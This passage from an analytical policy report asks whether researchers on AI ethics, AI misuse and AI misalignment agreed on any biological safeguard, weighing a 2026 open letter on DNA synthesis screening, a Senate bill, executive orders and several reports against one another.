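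Two statements in the letter make it easier for sceptics to sign. The first is that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The signatories point out that scientists and governments have recognised the case for screening for decades, and that DNA suppliers formed a consortium to develop voluntary safeguards in 2009, long before chatbots became a concern. The second is about the finding that AI systems now outperform virologists on difficult laboratory questions. The signatories call the evidence on what this means for present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

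Both statements are consistent with the sceptical review at FAccT, and Kapoor, who co-wrote the review, evidently accepted them. He also had to accept that there is "a real possibility" that AI will meaningfully erode the knowledge barriers that have stopped people from obtaining biological weapons. That claim is also consistent with the review, which called biological harm from AI a future risk. It is much weaker than the warning a *Fortune* headline attributed to the chief executives, that AI was making it too easy to create bioweapons.

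But the letter's wording let people support screening whatever they thought of AI, so their signatures are evidence that they agree on this safeguard, not that they agree on how much danger AI has added. The letter also would not oblige any AI company to test or restrict a model.

### The signatories by camp

The list that the Foundation for American Innovation published has 127 names. All are individuals, and most are biologists, biotechnology executives or former officials.

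People who focus on misuse are well represented among the signatories. They include Kevin Esvelt; Jonas Sandbrink, who had called for compulsory screening in 2023; Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; the head of SecureBio; and several people who had run biosecurity policy at the White House.

DNA suppliers make up another large group, with four signatories from Twist Bioscience alone. They have a commercial reason to want a law. Jason Gammack, who signed as head of the supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, explains it in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally turns a customer away, so a company that skips it may win the sale. Compulsory screening would remove that advantage. This interest helps explain why the safeguard has attracted industry support, though it doesn't make the suppliers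 wrong.

Kapoor is the signatory with the clearest link to AI ethics research, though he is a borderline case. Three other signatories work on related subjects. Aviya Skowron is head of policy at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open-weight models, and was among the 25 co-authors on the 2024 paper about open models that Kapoor led. Ben Brooks used to run public policy at the image-generation company Stability AI and is now an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor known for his work on copyright and the internet. None of the three appears to publish regularly at FAccT or AIES.

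In a note that the Berkman Klein Center circulated, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), Brooks wrote that the letter "brings together some unusual bedfellows". The letter did bring together people on both sides of the dispute over open-weight models. Kapoor, Skowron and Brooks have all defended open models against proposed restrictions or worked for organisations that release them, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private. The letter did less to bridge the dispute over present harms, because hardly any of the signatories work mainly on discrimination, surveillance or labour.

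No representative of the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League, Data and Society or the Ada Lovelace Institute signed. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Deborah Raji and Margaret Mitchell did not sign either. Tristan Harris did, but he is outside the field as defined here.

The misalignment camp is hardly better represented. Nobody signed for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research, METR, the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists who warn about losing control of AI, didn't sign either. The argument that the camp took part rests mostly on company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement about extinction. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who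 works on alignment at OpenAI, is probably a better example of someone from the camp.

It is doubtful that these people are chiefly worried about misaligned AI. Amodei has written about that danger for years, but he has also been one of the most prominent people warning about biological misuse, and he runs a company that sells AI. The letter therefore includes all three camps only on a generous count, because two of them have just one borderline representative each.

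### What a missing name can show

A person can be missing from the list because they disagreed, they were too busy, or nobody asked them, so the absence of AI ethics organisations does not prove that they oppose compulsory screening.

A single missing name is weak evidence that a researcher opposes screening, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of a field supports screening and half opposes it. The organisers contact one researcher in ten, and half of the supporters they contact sign, but none of the opponents do. A supporter then has a 95% chance of not appearing on the list, and an opponent has a 100% chance. Learning only that a particular researcher had not signed should therefore raise the estimated probability that they oppose screening from 50% to about 51%.

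The absence of a whole group could mean more. If a hundred supporters each had an independent 5% chance of signing, the chance that none of them signed would be below 1%. But their chances are not independent, because organisers write to people they know, who then tell their colleagues. Kapoor, Brooks and Lessig all have ties to the Berkman Klein Center, which is consistent with this kind of recruitment. If the organisers had few contacts at DAIR or the AI Now Institute, it is possible that nobody there saw the letter before it came out.

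Researchers who did see it might have refused to sign for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Someone who has spent years criticising AI companies may not want to have their name below Altman's and Amodei's on a list that newspapers will present as a warning from the industry. Others may work for organisations that discourage staff from signing open letters, or may have disliked the demand for records.

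A missing signature does not show opposition to screening. Arvind Narayanan did not sign, although he has argued for screening in print with Kapoor, who did. The Future of Life Institute is also absent, although it funded a workshop report that includes stronger screening among its policy options.

No AI ethics researcher appears to have published a refusal to sign or an argument against compulsory screening, either of which would be much better evidence of opposition.

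### The Senate bill

The letter's signatories praised "the legislative efforts currently underway" without naming a bill, so signing it did not mean endorsing one. Wentzel, however, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he hoped the letter would help Congress pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026 with a single Democratic co-sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) credits an earlier bill from two Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey, with first proposing mandatory screening standards.

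The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States would have to screen orders against an official list of dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identity and legitimacy. The rules would also cover companies that make or resell benchtop machines. Auditors would check compliance, partly by trying to get past suppliers' checks in surprise tests. A court could order an individual who broke the rules to pay up to $500,000, and a company up to $750,000. The department would have to review the rules at least every two years.

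Some of the bill's provisions would reduce the intrusion on customers. Suppliers could share information about suspicious orders only in a form that protects privacy, and the public could not obtain customers' details from those reports through freedom of information requests. Clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. But the bill would let suppliers offer faster reviews to accredited universities and other institutions with a record of legitimacy, which could leave start-ups and community laboratories waiting longer. It gives customers no right to appeal if a supplier turns them away.

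The bill never mentions AI. It also lacks an explicit requirement to keep records of orders, which the letter's signatories wanted. Its other main sections would set up a place to test new biosecurity tools and give the White House 90 days to assess how the government oversees biological risks and to plan improvements.

Unlike the letter, the bill has attracted endorsements from organisations. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) lists endorsements from a congressional commission on biotechnology, a research consortium, and four companies, including Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also supports the bill, and Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* announced the support of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Johns Hopkins Center for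 Health Security (2026) called the bill a positive step, and Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed it in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, published on the Federation of American Scientists website.

None of these organisations belongs to the AI ethics field or is typical of the misalignment camp. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the political momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, industry support, and incidents that raised worries about biosecurity. If they are right, the bill's backers had no particular need to win over AI ethics researchers.

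The momentum had not produced a law by 12 November 2026. A related House bill, introduced on 31 August, had gone to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The House had passed the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, but that bill is about standards. Gammack notes that a California bill would set requirements in that state similar to those in the Senate bill.

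The White House acted first, issuing a policy on 5 November that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must use software that the standards agency NIST has verified, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules could cost their whole institution its funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

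It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money, and a future president could change it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. Because the Senate bill has a lead sponsor from each party, the change may matter less for screening than for more divisive AI legislation.

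### President Biden's order as a joint package

Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined the concerns of the different camps in a single document. It included measures on synthetic DNA and biological models, instructions for agencies to tackle algorithmic discrimination in housing, public benefits, criminal justice and hiring by federal contractors, and provisions on models that might evade human control. The order would be a strong candidate for an agreement if a package of measures were enough to count as one.

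But an executive order needs only the president's signature, so its supporters could praise the part they liked and ignore the rest, and they largely did. Civil rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union concentrated on discrimination. In a U.S. Congress (2024) letter, five Democrats and five Republicans welcomed the order's plans for screening synthetic DNA and asked the White House to carry them out promptly. They wanted regular tests of suppliers, a secure database of dangerous sequences, and customer checks modelled on those that banks use. They did not mention the order's civil rights provisions.

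The ten legislators wrote that AI had raised concerns about easier access to pathogens. They cited the MIT classroom exercise and RAND's experiment, although RAND had found no significant uplift. They also acknowledged that making a pathogen from synthetic DNA was "still not straightforward in practice". They reached a bipartisan position without settling the dispute over evidence, as the signatories of the 2026 letter later did.

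One of the ten was Ed Markey. His separate bills on biological threats and discriminatory algorithms show that a politician can support both halves of the package, but not that AI ethics researchers supported the biological half or that biosecurity specialists supported the civil rights half.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the federal screening rules that had grown out of it lasted until the middle of the year, when another of his orders overrode them, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). That second order also called for replacement rules, which became the policy of November 2026. Nothing replaced the original order's civil rights provisions. If the package had rested on a real bargain, in which each group defended the other's priorities, biosecurity specialists might have fought harder for those provisions.

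### Reports, red lines and restricted data

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has a better mix of people than any other candidate. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on about a hundred experts. Its writers included Deborah Raji, Kapoor and Nicole Wheeler, a British researcher who works on DNA screening. Narayanan, Hinton and Russell were senior advisers. The report covers biological weapons as well as bias and loss of control, but it summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. Its contributors disagreed on many points. Their participation shows that the camps, which rarely write papers together, can work on the same document, but not that they support any particular safeguard.

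In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio and Hinton, called for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their statement mentioned engineered pandemics in the same sentence as mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations, so people from every camp could find their main concern in it. But it left governments to decide where the red lines should be, so a signatory might have had in mind a ban on AI-designed pathogens or one on mass surveillance. The statement therefore doesn't count as an agreement on biological safeguards, regardless of who signed it.

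A much more specific 2026 proposal would restrict access to a narrow set of biological data that could help AI systems design dangerous viruses. More than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Most biological data would remain open, and legitimate researchers could still use the restricted part, much as they use sensitive health records. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who helped write the framework, told Axios that nobody should post such data online where "no one can track who downloads it". Some developers already exclude data on viruses from training, but they lack expert guidance on which data matter.

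The proposal should interest AI ethics researchers, who have written extensively about what goes into training data and who may use it. Axios identifies the endorsers mainly by university, however, which doesn't show which camp they belong to. The proposal specifies a safeguard and has public support, but the claim that it united the three camps remains unproven.

The people least likely to agree may be the *AI 2027* team, a leading part of the misalignment camp, and Narayanan and Kapoor, two critics of AI hype. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems rapidly surpass humans and may escape their control, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology. In late 2025 the two groups published a list of things they agreed on. They supported transparency and auditing for AI companies, wanted governments to understand the industry better, and thought that AI systems should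 not yet control critical infrastructure. The list does not include any specific biological safeguard, and nobody from the misuse camp took part.

The Future of Life Institute paid for a workshop on AI and biological risks in Washington in June 2025, attended by more than 50 experts from universities, industry and government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants saw value in combining several defences, including controls on AI models, synthesis screening, monitoring and preparation for outbreaks. The organisers then drew up a list of policy options, including wider synthesis screening, but made clear that listing an option did not mean that any participant endorsed it. The workshop is therefore weak evidence of who would sign an agreement.

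| Candidate | Particular biological safeguard | Public assent | Camps clearly involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, June 2026 | Synthesis screening | Yes, from individuals | Misuse; one or more borderline members of each other camp | Passes on a generous count |
| Senate bill, 2026 | Synthesis screening | Yes, from organisations | Misuse | Fails |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Several | Only for separate parts | No joint supporters from all three | Fails |
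| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | None recommended | No | All three | Fails |
| Call for red lines, 2025 | None specified | Yes, from individuals and organisations | Misalignment | Fails |
| Biological data proposal, 2026 | Restricted access to data | Yes, from researchers | Misuse | Unproven |
| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025 | None | Yes, from the authors | Ethics and misalignment | Fails |
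| Washington workshop, 2025 | Several discussed | No | Misuse and misalignment | Fails |

A few signatures could change these results. If Narayanan and Bengio had also signed the June letter, it would have passed even on a strict count of individuals, but it would still have lacked an organisation from the AI ethics field. Both men could have signed without changing anything they had said about how dangerous AI is.
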